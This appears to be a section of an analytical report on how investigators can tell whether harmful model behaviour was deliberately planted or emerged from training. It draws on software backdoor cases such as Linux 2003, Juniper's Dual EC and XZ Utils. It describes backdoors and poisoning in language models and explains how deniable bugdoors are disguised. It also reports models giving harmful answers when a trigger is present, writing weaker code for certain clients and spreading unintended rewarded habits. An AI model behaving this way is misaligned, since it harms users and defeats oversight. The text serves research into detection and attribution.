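# Planted or Emergent? Standards of Evidence for Attributing Harmful Model Behavior to Tampering

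## What does it mean to say that a model was tampered with?

Model tampering means deliberately altering an AI model, without disclosing it, so that it behaves in ways its users would object to if they knew. Suspicion tends to begin with behavior that users can't explain. For example, a company might run a language model, a program that generates text and computer code, on its own machines and find that the code has more security holes when a request names one kind of customer than when it names another. Someone may have trained the model to do this, or training may have produced the difference without anyone choosing it, and nobody outside the developer knows which. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported such a difference in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application when the stated client was a US defense contractor.

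### How a behavior gets into a model

Programmers write ordinary software as a series of instructions, but they train a language model. The model is a neural network, a web of simple units with connections of varying strength between them, and training adjusts those strengths each time the network makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these strengths weights, the standard term. A finished model consists of billions of these numbers.

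The first long stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, and over weeks or months the network learns the patterns in them. No person can read a collection of that size. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that collecting data from so many public sources exposes developers to data poisoning, in which an adversary controls part of the training data. A network could also learn to associate some group of customers with worse code without any adversary, if text about that group happened to appear alongside such code.

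Fine-tuning continues the training on much smaller datasets, such as ideal answers that people have written to sample requests. Developers can check these datasets more easily, but they often rely on many outside contributors to produce them, which gives an attacker another opportunity to insert poisoned data. Reinforcement learning then scores the model's own outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scoring rule can reward behavior its designers didn't intend.

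A model can also be altered after its release. Some companies only offer access through their own servers, but others publish the weights for anyone to download and run ("open weights"), and anyone can then alter them and republish the result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists parties other than the original developer who could introduce a hidden behavior, including people who fine-tune the model further, merge it with another or compress it, and a compromised download service. Standing instructions or stored memory in the surrounding software can also make a model behave differently under some condition, even if its weights are unchanged.

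Before the company considers training, then, it has to check whether its file is the one the developer published and what its own software adds to each request. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), researchers still lack dependable ways to establish a model's identity and how it has been changed since release. Watermarks are meant to help, but ordinary modifications such as fine-tuning or merging can make them undetectable.

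Later training does not reliably remove behaviors a model learned earlier. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which hidden behaviors in a pretrained model survived fine-tuning, and others in which they survived safety training. So the last party to change the weights may have had nothing to do with the behavior.

### Neutral words and loaded ones

Conditional behavior appears only when some feature, called the trigger, is present in the input or the situation. A trigger might be a word, a topic or a date. Neither term implies that anyone designed the behavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the remark was about a fishing trip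 instead. The researchers had planted the poisonous recipes, but they had not trained the model to give harmful answers in small talk. This is a conditional form of emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow task.

A "backdoor," by contrast, is a hidden function that someone put into software or a model on purpose. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon make intent part of the definition for software, where the person who builds in the backdoor knows about it and the user does not. The term carries the same assumption in machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues define a backdoor poisoning attack by a behavior that an adversary selected, and they expressly exclude accidental flaws from their catalogue, which is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks. But an engineer who uses the word for the code puzzle has already assumed intent, probably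 without noticing.

A bugdoor is a backdoor made to look like an ordinary programming mistake. The term comes from software security. In the mailing-list post *Bugdoor vs Backdoor*, Aitel (2024) remarked that people poorly understand why anyone would choose a backdoor over several bugdoors. Bugdoors complicate the code puzzle because an inattentive developer's model would also produce insecure code, so an innocent explanation is always available.

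Planted behavior is behavior that someone knowingly caused a model to have and did not disclose. Emergent behavior is behavior that training produced without anyone intending it. A developer who announces that its model will refuse certain requests has built in a conditional behavior, but the behavior is not planted because it was disclosed. The intent must apply to the behavior itself, since a developer can deliberately choose a training step without knowing one of its effects. In a harder case, a developer discovers an accidental behavior before release and ships the model without disclosing it. The behavior is still emergent in origin, though failing to disclose it is a separate fault.

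### Five claims that people run together

An accusation of tampering bundles several claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before it.

1. The behavior is real. Language models vary their answers from one attempt to the next, so this takes enough samples to rule out chance.
2. It depends on a condition. Here the investigator needs pairs of requests that differ in one feature and are otherwise alike, as with the road trip and the fishing trip.
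3. A particular part of training caused it. Showing this takes training records, or experiments that repeat the training with the suspect part left out.
4. Someone intended it. Evidence of cause is not enough, because the same dataset or scoring rule could have got there by carelessness.
5. A named party did it. Attribution, in this sense, is the judgment that an act was deliberate and that a particular party carried it out.

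In practice, the steps of the ladder are not always established in order. If one company did all the training, its identity is known from the start and the open question is its intent. If someone poisoned a public dataset, the malice could be obvious while the culprit remains unknown.

A harmless case shows what each kind of evidence can establish. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI investigated complaints about the model's verbal habits and counted words in ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The count was good evidence that the model's output had changed, but it didn't show why. A fashion in internet text, a quirk of fine-tuning or a prank by an employee could each have produced the same increase.

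The condition, found some months later, was a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses. This is still not a matched comparison, since people who want a nerdy assistant may well ask it more about fantasy games.

To find the cause, OpenAI's staff needed material that no outsider has. They compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained words for creatures such as goblins with outputs for the same task that did not. The score meant to encourage a nerdy style was higher for the creature versions in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. They also tracked the habit during training and saw it grow by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, so a behavior rewarded under one condition had spread to others. The company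 had wanted to encourage playfulness, and wrote that it had given these rewards "unknowingly".

Outsiders have to take that last part on trust, which is easy when the subject is as harmless as goblins. Suppose the model had instead written insecure code for one country's contractors. Anyone with the published weights could still have counted how often it did so, and could have tested the condition better than OpenAI's traffic figures did. But the scores and the training outputs would have stayed inside the company, and outsiders would have had much less reason to believe what it said about its own intentions.

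### Source code has lines and a history

Backdoors in conventional software are easier to start investigating. An analyst can read the source code, find the line that checks for a secret password, and see what happens next. Most projects also keep a log of who changed which line and when. Thomas and Francillon require an analyst who has found the mechanism to also show that it was part of the developer's own design, for instance from the version logs of an open-source program or the differences between successive versions of a closed one. This doesn't always settle intent, because manufacturers often explain a backdoor as a debugging function that someone forgot to remove. But the dispute is then about a specific change, usually with a date and an author.

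A model's weights can't be read line by line like source code. No single number among the billions means "if the client is American", and comparing two versions of a model shows that many numbers changed slightly, but not why.

Developers don't usually publish a model's training history either. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the official documents for 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria for pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, and the best met 10. Of these 27, 23 stated how much data was used, but only five adequately described how it was acquired, and none supplied the training code or enough information to reconstruct the data. Newer releases do not reliably disclose more. Across 24 comparisons of successive models, scores fell in 11 and rose in six. Meta's Llama went from 10 to 6 and then 8, while DeepSeek fell from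 6 to 3. The gap in disclosure is probably wider than these figures suggest, because the audit left out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where a narrow conditional behavior could also enter.

A minority of developers publish their data and code along with the weights. The 14 such entries in the audit each met at least 14 points, partly because the group was defined by access to data and code. Such openness probably would not expose tampering. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) concludes that transparency about data and weights does little to help detect a poisoned model. Users cannot verify that the developer trained on the data it published, and some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, whose contents can change at any time. *OPEN-1B* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders have no guarantee of how an open-source model was trained unless they can reproduce the training computation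 exactly. Its remedy is a model whose entire pretraining computation others can check.

But that pessimism is mostly about detection. Once someone has found a behavior and wants to know where it came from, even an unverified dataset is useful. Investigators can search it for the customer's name or retrain a small model without the suspicious part, and they can't do either with the weights alone. This is why provenance, the record of where a model, its data and its changes came from, matters so much in disputes over whether a behavior was planted.

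### Who needs an answer

How many of the five claims have to be established depends on who is asking. A buyer doesn't need all five. If the model reliably writes weaker code for the buyer's customers, that is reason enough to drop it or review all its output, whoever is to blame. Many firms are in this position. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) names Thomson Reuters and Airbnb among the companies that use models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Intent still matters to a buyer, because someone who planted one behavior may have planted others and hidden them better. A clean result on the next round of tests would therefore be less reassuring than after an accident.

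Unless developers know what caused a behavior, they can only suppress it. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it discovered what caused its models' mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 mentioned them too, so the company fell back on a written instruction in its coding tool telling the model to avoid them.

Regulators have more latitude because they can require testing or disclosure for a reproducible hazard without finding anyone guilty. It is harder to justify banning one company's or one country's models on that basis if the stated reason is sabotage. Matsuoka treats national origin as neither evidence of a backdoor nor a technical category of risk. He accepts a security problem observed in a released model as real, but not as proof of malice, and he does not take a laboratory demonstration that researchers can poison a model as evidence that a vendor poisoned one. This seems right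 as a rule about technical evidence, though an intelligence agency would presumably still ask who had a motive.

To convict someone of sabotage, a court needs proof of every element, including who did it. Civil claims can require less. A customer who sues for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused harm, but can win without proving that anyone intended the code to be weak.

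## How did investigators show that software backdoors were deliberate?

Engineers argued over whether software flaws were deliberate long before anyone asked the question about a language model. Three incidents have enough public evidence to show how investigators answered it, or failed to: an attempt to alter the Linux kernel in 2003, changes to Juniper Networks' firewalls that became public in 2015, and the compromise of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, in 2024. In all three, investigators could learn what a change did by reading the code or reconstructing it from the finished program. Their reasons for calling the change deliberate came largely from other evidence, especially evidence of how it got into the software.

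### Linux, 2003: a missing equals sign

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system and controls what every other program may do. In 2003 its developers kept the master copy in a system called BitKeeper, where every change came with a short explanation and a pointer to the record of its approval. Some of them disliked BitKeeper, so an automatic process maintained a second copy in another system, CVS, and nobody had any reason to edit that copy directly.

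On November 5, 2003, Larry McVoy, the founder of the company behind BitKeeper, told Linux kernel developers in *BK2CVS problem* (McVoy, 2003) that a routine check had flagged one file, that he had already repaired it, and that someone might have been trying to break into the machine that held it.

About two hours later they had worked out that the inserted lines gave administrator, or "root", access to any program that used two unusual options together when calling wait4, a function that lets one program wait for another to finish. The lines looked like a check that returned an error if a program used those options while running as root, whose user number is 0. But the C programming language compares values with two equals signs and assigns them with one. The inserted line had only one, so it set the user number to 0 instead of checking it. The error never appeared, because C treats an assignment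 of 0 as "false". When one developer suggested that this was an attempt to backdoor the kernel, McVoy agreed and admitted that he had missed the single equals sign himself.

The Linux attempt used one equals sign where a comparison needs two, a mistake programmers often make. Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, collected malicious code written to look harmless and found that many samples, including the Linux attempt, imitate common mistakes. The code alone therefore left carelessness as a possible explanation. InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) gives one reason to doubt it. The wait4 function has no need for user IDs, so the line wouldn't belong there even with the supposed typo corrected.

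The records were harder to explain as a mistake. According to CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, a post by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, the change had no pointer to an approval, had never been approved, and didn't exist in the master copy. Someone had apparently broken into the CVS server and inserted it there. The server's log listed the author as "davem", the kernel developer David Miller, but Linux Today's *Linux Kernel 'Back Door' Attempt* calls that credit erroneous. An honest mistake would not have required a break-in or the use of another developer's name.

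On the blog Freedom to Tinker, Felten called the change "definitely" an attempt to insert a backdoor, and said we would probably never know who made it. Debian's *CVE-2003-1161* confirms that the change never reached a released kernel. The developers had good grounds to infer intent almost at once, although they still hadn't identified who was responsible ten years later.

### Juniper, 2015: a disguised password and a replaced number

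Juniper's NetScreen devices are firewalls that also run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between distant sites. In December 2015, Juniper announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the devices' operating system. The code could let an attacker log in as an administrator and let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic. Juniper published repaired versions with little explanation, so outside researchers compared them with the affected ones.

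Rapid7's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015) describes how its researchers found the login flaw. Juniper had rebuilt its old releases with as few changes as possible, so the researchers had little to search through. In an affected release, the login routine compared the password with a fixed piece of text, and anyone who typed that text got in, whatever username they gave. The repaired release had no such comparison. The text looked like one of the program's many templates for printing debugging messages, and Rapid7 presumed that whoever chose it wanted readers to mistake it for one.

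The usual excuse of a forgotten debugging function is unconvincing here, because a programmer who adds a temporary test password has no reason to disguise it. The disguise hid the password in official releases for about two years. After Juniper's announcement, an employee of the security company Fox-IT reported finding it within six hours. Rapid7 dated the password's first appearance to a release in late 2013, but *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a later study of the incident, dates the same release to April 2013.

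The decryption flaw was much harder to see. Encryption depends on numbers that nobody can guess, which a device makes with a random number generator. The generator keeps a hidden number, called its state, and uses it to calculate each output and the next state. Anyone who learns the state can run the same calculation and predict every later output.

ScreenOS used a generator called Dual EC. It works with two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added to one another. Adding a point to itself s times gives a multiple of it, such as sP. If s is the current state and x() stands for the first coordinate of a point, each step (slightly simplified) goes as follows:

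- output = x(sQ)
- next state = x(sP)

Calculating sQ from s is quick, but no publicly known method can recover s from sQ in a feasible time. An attacker who knows a number d for which P = dQ can still use an output to find the generator's next state. The attacker reconstructs the point sQ from the output and multiplies it by d. Since d × sQ equals s × dQ, the result is sP, whose first coordinate is the next state. The generator discards 16 bits of each output to hide the point, but the attacker can recover it by trying only about 65,000 possibilities.

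It isn't feasible to calculate d from P and Q, but whoever chooses Q can pick d first and derive Q from it. When a ScreenOS device set up a VPN connection, it sent one random value unencrypted and took a secret key from the same generator. An eavesdropper who knew d could use the unencrypted value to recover the generator's state, predict the secret key and decrypt the connection. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues confirmed this in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* by putting their own Q into the firmware and decrypting connections from recorded traffic.

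In 2012 someone replaced Juniper's Q with a different one. The only other relevant difference between the affected and repaired versions was the expected answer to a self-test that checks the generator. This suggests the replacement was deliberate, because a corrupted file or a mistyped digit would probably have made the self-test fail, and someone had changed the expected answer to match the new Q. Checkoway and colleagues had to do the same when they installed their own Q.

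The new Q itself gave no sign of malice, though. A Q derived from a known d is statistically identical to a random one, and the device's output looks equally random with either, so no test of that output could have exposed the change. Checkoway and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume that the new Q was malicious because Juniper had reported that an intruder put it there.

The same researchers found a much less clear-cut problem in an older release. Juniper had stated in 2013 that its use of Dual EC was safe, partly because ScreenOS passed the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the values an eavesdropper needs. In fact, the second generator never ran. Two routines shared a counter, and the first left it at its final value, so the loop that should have run the second generator exited immediately. In the last release before Dual EC, the counter had been local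 to one routine.

That change came in 2008, in the same release that introduced Dual EC and several other changes that helped an eavesdropper. The device began to restart its random numbers from Dual EC at every request, whereas it had previously restarted them from another source after every 10,000 requests. The random value it sent unencrypted grew from 20 bytes to 32, and the attack needs at least 26. The device also began to generate these values in advance, usually before the secret key, which often let an eavesdropper break a connection using only that connection's traffic.

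Nobody has shown that any of this was deliberate. Sharing a counter is poor practice, but programmers do it. Preparing values in advance makes sense when a generator is slow, and Dual EC took roughly 125 times as long as its predecessor. Checkoway and colleagues called the combination a "perfect storm" but made no accusation. As far as outsiders know, Juniper's own engineers made the changes and were authorized to do so, so there was no missing approval to find. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* lists the company's version history, bug reports, archived e-mail and engineers' memories as evidence that might settle the question. Juniper has refused or failed to provide further details.

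Reporters later learned more than the researchers could. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) cites a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees, who said that the Pentagon had made Dual EC a condition for some future contracts. This would explain why Juniper included the generator, but not why the counter changed.

Bloomberg also attributed the 2012 intrusion to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. It cited two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document its reporters had reviewed. According to these sources, the hackers stole the source code from an engineer's computer and soon returned to alter it on the server where Juniper prepared new releases. The sources also said the hackers came back in 2014 to add the password, but that date conflicts with the firmware evidence.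 China's foreign ministry objected to such accusations "in the absence of conclusive evidence". Juniper had publicly blamed a state's hackers without naming the state.

Outsiders can't check this attribution because the document is not public, but anyone with the two firmware files can repeat the comparison that exposed the password and the new Q.

### The older suspicion about Dual EC

Cryptographers had distrusted Dual EC for years before anyone tampered with Juniper's copy. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect government systems, had designed it. NIST, the US standards institute, adopted it as one of four approved generators in 2006. The standard included values for P and Q but no explanation of where they came from.

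The first complaints were about quality. Two papers in 2006 showed that the generator's output was slightly biased and so did not meet the basic requirement for random numbers. It was also about a thousand times slower than the alternatives. In August 2007, Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack that uses d in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. In their slides, they said that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer had been aware of the problem.

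Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, compared d to a skeleton key and noted that the NSA might hold it, or one employee, or nobody. He found the algorithm puzzling on any theory, because it was too obvious for sabotage and too slow for anyone to choose willingly. The designers could easily have removed the doubt. If they had calculated Q from a published starting value by a fixed procedure, nobody could have picked d first. The standard offered users such a procedure as an option, but Kelsey, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, knew of no one who had used it.

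For six years, therefore, critics could show that the designer had the means and opportunity to plant a backdoor, but not that it had done so. When Schneier raised the issue, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm.

Leaked documents changed this in September 2013, when the *New York Times* reported on classified NSA memos from Edward Snowden, a former contractor. The newspaper said the memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, and that they described the effort to get the standard adopted as "a challenge in finesse". In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products.

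*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces e-mails from 2004 that became public in 2014. In them, John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who worked on the standard with him, answered that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, which is the secret an attacker would need. He added that they could have generated Q in a neutral way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. This exchange is better evidence than the algorithm's strangeness, because it shows that someone proposed the safe method during drafting and that the NSA rejected it. The ban on discussion is weaker evidence, since the NSA routinely keeps things secret, although Bernstein and colleagues found it hard to imagine a legitimate reason for the ban.

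Richard George, a senior NSA official until 2011, defended the agency in 2014. He said it had wanted Dual EC for its own use, expected nobody else to adopt something so slow, and was happy for others to choose their own P and Q. Bernstein and colleagues reply that products needed the NSA's P and Q to obtain official certification, and that the NSA has not publicly explained this rule or its payment to RSA.

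George also challenged critics to show that the attack worked in practice. A team that included Bernstein and his coauthors did so against several widely used software libraries. The team used its own values of P and Q, and the attack took between about a second and three hours on a small research cluster, depending on the library. But this showed only that someone who had d could read traffic. Nobody has publicly produced the d that belongs to the standard's Q. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, still wrote that the NSA "is alleged" to have chosen the points for this purpose.

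Poor records made the case harder to reconstruct. Kelsey reported that NIST's staff often struggled to find old drafts, meeting minutes and internal analyses. Minutes published with an outside committee's review (NIST, 2014) show that the institute had examined the episode but not formally investigated it. The committee judged the reconstruction to be as thorough as the records and time allowed. NIST didn't need to prove what the NSA had intended before acting against Dual EC. It had already advised everyone to stop using the algorithm in 2013, and it removed it in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

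### XZ Utils, 2024: a trusted maintainer

XZ Utils compresses files, and nearly every Linux system includes its library, liblzma. SSH, the program that handles remote logins, loads this library indirectly on some systems. In March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using an unusual amount of processing power. He had also seen errors from valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the malicious code came from the XZ project itself, though he had first suspected Debian's copy of the package.

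Two releases contained the backdoor, one from late February and one from March 9. In a follow-up on the same mailing list, Patrakov (2024) repeated Freund's description of most of it as hidden in two compressed files among the project's test data. Reviewers expect to find unreadable data there because compression tools have to be tested on damaged and odd files. One of the files was even labeled corrupt in its name. Another part of the backdoor was only in the packaged releases. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) noted that anyone who downloaded a release got the compromised code, but inspecting the public repository would have revealed nothing amiss.

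The backdoor would run an attacker's command only if the login attempt carried a signature made with one particular private key. Everyone else could log in as usual, apart from the delay that Freund had noticed. A programming mistake may let strangers in, but it is hard to think of one that would check for a cryptographic signature first.

The person whose account had added the files could still have been innocent if someone had hacked the account. Freund, quoted in Delalande (2024), thought this less likely than direct involvement, because the activity had gone on for several weeks and the same person had written to various mailing lists about "fixes" for the trouble the hidden code was causing. An intruder would have had to keep up those conversations without the account's owner noticing.

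The account belonged to "Jia Tan", who had begun sending the project small, useful patches in late 2021. In 2022, other accounts with hardly any trace elsewhere online pressed the project's overstretched maintainer, Lasse Collin, to accept more help. By 2023, Jia Tan was publishing releases. This history would prove little on its own, since many honest contributors earn trust the same way, but together with the backdoor it suggests a plan that took more than two years. More than a year after Freund's discovery, nobody had publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name stood for one person or a group.

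### Would a language model provide the same evidence?

In the Linux and XZ cases, investigators established intent but never learned who was responsible. With Dual EC and Juniper's 2008 changes, everyone knew which organization had done the work but argued about what it had intended. The cases differ because an outsider has to break in or deceive someone, and the deception is itself evidence of bad intent. But an organization that weakens its own product leaves a record that looks like ordinary work. If a model's own developer trained a harmful behavior into it, the case would resemble Dual EC far more than the Linux attempt, and investigators should expect a dispute about intent.

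Concealment was strong evidence of intent in software because an analyst could point to where each disguise was. Model weights contain no readable text to disguise. The nearest equivalent would be training examples made to look ordinary, and an investigator would need the training data to find them. A narrow trigger cannot prove that someone was hiding something, even though a behavior that affects only some customers will escape most tests. The model that gave harmful answers about fishing trips had picked up its condition without anyone choosing it.

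Access reserved for one party is rarer and is stronger evidence of intent. The NSA calls this "nobody but us", and both Dual EC and the XZ backdoor fit the description. A close counterpart would be a model that behaved harmfully only after receiving a long, random-looking string. Training on ordinary text would be unlikely to link a specific harmful response to such a string, although models do sometimes react oddly to rare strings.

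The suspected behavior of Qwen3-Coder involves no private key. Anyone can tell the model that the client is a US defense contractor, and anyone who finds the resulting security hole can exploit it. Investigators therefore lack one of the best signs of design, but they can't conclude that the behavior was an accident, because a saboteur may only want the code to be weak. They can at least test the model's code for weaknesses, whereas Juniper's customers could not have seen the replaced Q in any output.

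A model can have an irregular change history too, but outsiders can see only part of it. If a downloaded file differs from the one the developer published, somebody changed it after release, which is about as informative as the missing approval in the Linux case. Records of changes during training are usually inside the company. Outsiders can at least test successive versions of a model to see when a behavior first appeared, much as Rapid7 searched old releases for the password. They will usually learn less, because Juniper's repaired releases differed from the affected ones in little besides the backdoor, whereas a new version of a model may differ in training data, scoring rules and size all at once.

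Investigators can use people's conduct as evidence whether they suspect tampering in a compression library or a model. Someone who invents an identity to get a dataset accepted, or who argues against the safer of two methods, leaves messages behind. The XZ project's discussions were public, so strangers could read them within hours of Freund's post. Companies train most large models in private, so the corresponding discussions would be in internal emails, like those Juniper has not released.

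Leaked and official documents can also be evidence of tampering with models. For Dual EC, they provided evidence of intent that six years of mathematical analysis had not. Their value depends on how much of them others can read. Bernstein and colleagues could print Johnson's e-mail in full, whereas readers of the Bloomberg report have to trust journalists' descriptions of a document they cannot see. An internal instruction to weaken code for certain customers would be stronger evidence of intent than any number of tests on the model's output. A court can order a company to hand over such an instruction if it exists, but a customer who has only the weights has no way to compel its release.

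## When can a planted flaw pass for an honest mistake?

A planted flaw can pass for an honest mistake when a careless programmer could have written the same thing and nobody had to break in or lie to get it accepted. The missing equals sign of 2003 looked like a careless error, but the break-in showed that it was planted. If a regular Linux contributor had submitted it through the usual approval process, anyone who caught it would probably have recorded an ordinary bug. Security researchers have tried to define when such flaws stop being mistakes, and their definitions differ mainly in how they handle intent.

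### What counts as a backdoor

Thomas and Francillon's 2018 framework divides every backdoor into four parts, and a backdoor needs all four to work. The input source is where the attacker's signal comes from, such as a network connection or the system clock. The trigger is the condition the signal has to meet. The payload is what the program then does to reach the fourth part, the privileged state, in which the attacker can see or do something that should be off limits.

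One of their examples is a D-Link router whose settings page normally required a login. The input source was the network connection. The trigger compared the browser's self-reported name with a fixed string. The payload was a single step that skipped the login, and the privileged state was a session with a legitimate user's rights. The string includes the words "joel backdoor" when read backwards, so it would be hard to argue that it got there by accident.

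Thomas and Francillon separate backdoors from accidental vulnerabilities by comparing three versions of a system: the one its developer (or whoever added the backdoor) has in mind, the one that actually exists, and the one the user expects. A backdoor is present in the first two but not the third, while an accidental vulnerability is present only in the system that actually exists.

Nobody can inspect what a developer had in mind, so one approach classifies a suspected backdoor by how its trigger leads to its payload. If the program contains an explicit path from one to the other, the backdoor counts as intentional. Sometimes an attacker can reach the payload only by exploiting a bug, such as one that lets input overflow the memory set aside for it. The flaw then counts as a deniable backdoor if other evidence points to intent, and as an accidental vulnerability if none does. Under this approach,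 deniable backdoors and accidental vulnerabilities are technically indistinguishable.

All eleven real backdoors they examined had an explicit path, so they conclude that none was deniable and that the people responsible should be held accountable. That seems too quick for at least one of the eleven. Western Digital's My Cloud storage device logged a visitor in as administrator if the visitor's browser sent a cookie, a small piece of data, that labeled the visitor an administrator. A programmer had to write that check, so the path is explicit. But trusting a cookie is also a beginner's mistake, and whoever made it may not have realized that visitors can edit their cookies. The explicit path shows that someone wrote the check on purpose, but not that they understood what it would let strangers do.

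Thomas and Francillon's one deniable example is a research demonstration in which Andriesse and Bos altered the web server Nginx so that an apparent memory bug led to hidden instructions. The bug could pass for an accident, but the hidden instructions arguably could not once someone found them. Thomas and Francillon suggest looking for such evidence, including code that never runs in normal operation and only raises an attacker's privileges. An analyst can also ask whether there was any legitimate reason for the change that introduced the flaw. They concede that these methods rely on human intuition and don't amount to proof.

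Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposed a test with three parts, all of which a mechanism has to meet:

- Intent: it behaves in a way that subverts the purposes disclosed to the computer's owner.
- Consent: it is active without the owner's consent, or the owner can't turn it off.
- Access: someone whose role the owner doesn't know about can control it.

He adds that a mechanism isn't a backdoor simply because it is vulnerable. A manufacturer could leave a weakness in place on purpose, but he thinks this is hard to demonstrate.

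The two approaches would probably disagree about Apple's File Relay, a service that ran on millions of iPhones and iPads and bypassed the encryption of users' backups. Apple hadn't told users about it, and they couldn't disable it. After Zdziarski's research drew attention to the service in 2014, Apple described it as a diagnostic tool. Zdziarski judged that it met the consent and access parts of his test, but he left intent open because bypassing the encryption could have been an oversight. Under Thomas and Francillon's rule, it would be an intentional backdoor, because the service was an explicit part of the system and its users didn't expect it.

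Zdziarski would also treat disclosure differently from Thomas and Francillon. In the 1990s, AT&T built a secure telephone around the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed so that law enforcement could decrypt calls. The press had covered the chip, but the telephone's manual didn't mention this capability. Zdziarski counts only what the manufacturer told the user, so the telephone meets his definition of a backdoor despite the press coverage. Thomas and Francillon go by what the user expects, and note that expectations vary. On their account, the telephone could be a backdoor to an official who hadn't read the coverage but not to a colleague who had.

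Neither definition fits a model that writes weaker code for certain customers. The model doesn't give anyone access to a privileged state, and nobody controls it after release. Zdziarski excludes the destructive My Doom worm for the second reason. Even if someone had deliberately trained the model to write weaker code, "sabotage" would be more accurate. The useful part of both definitions here is the distinction between what the maker knew and what the user was told.

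### The price of deniability

Thomas and Francillon would call a bugdoor a deniable backdoor. Aitel wrote his post on bugdoors three days after Freund discovered the XZ backdoor, when many people were asking why anyone would go to so much trouble. He argued that it is easy to join a large project and contribute code that handles some input slightly wrong. Every serious hacking group he knew of had experimented with this. If someone notices the flaw, the contributor can apologize and fix it.

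A planted flaw has disadvantages once it is in place. Other hackers can find it, and so can fuzzers, which are programs that feed software random input until something breaks. Anyone with enough skill can then exploit it, including against the people who planted it. Bugs that corrupt memory also don't work every time, and Aitel warned that they fail "in the worst way, in the worst place, at the worst time". Tom Parker of the security company FusionX said in Dark Reading's *Supply Chain Woes* that when an attack of this kind fails on a router, the device tends to freeze or restart, which is likely to alert its owner.

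Aitel concluded that a bugdoor, unlike the XZ backdoor, can never be a "nobody but us" capability. Anyone can usually exploit a flaw that looks like a mistake, so an attacker who wants deniability has to give up exclusive access. The choice presumably depends on how much the attacker fears being caught and how much they care about third parties getting in.

### Can reviewers see intent in the code?

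Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest had to solve a simple data-processing problem with a program that looked innocent to other programmers but also did something malicious, such as miscounting votes. Shorter and more readable programs scored higher, so entrants couldn't rely on confusing the reader. The judges knew that every entry contained a deliberate flaw. Even so, according to the contest's *The 2013 Challenge*, the more than 40 entries that year were a lot to judge, especially because some entrants hadn't given any hint about their bugs.

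Wheeler had the same difficulty with an earlier competition, the Obfuscated V Contest of 2004, whose programs were meant to miscount votes while appearing to count them correctly. The organizers had published a short explanation of each trick. When he tried to match these explanations to specific lines of code, he found four that were wrong, misleading or incomplete. In one case, the explanation was a swap between the letter O and the digit 0, which was in the code, but a different error caused the miscount. Another entry, as published, contained no attack.

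The programs were small, and Wheeler was looking for malice he knew was there. A reviewer of real software has far more code to read and usually has no reason to suspect malice. But the contests can't show how often people mistake honest code for malicious code or the reverse, because they didn't mix honest programs with the deceptive ones.

Wheeler was fairly optimistic about prevention, because automatic warnings and stricter formatting rules can catch many of the mistakes that these tricks imitate. A warning about a single equals sign appears whether the programmer was careless or hostile. Such tools make software safer, but they don't help anyone judge intent.

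### The Minnesota patches

In 2021 the Linux kernel developers had to judge the intent behind real contributions, and some of them judged wrongly. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota had studied whether someone could get vulnerabilities into the kernel through "hypocrite commits", small changes that seem to fix one problem but create a worse one. In August 2020, as part of the study, they sent patches to kernel developers under false identities without telling them about the experiment.

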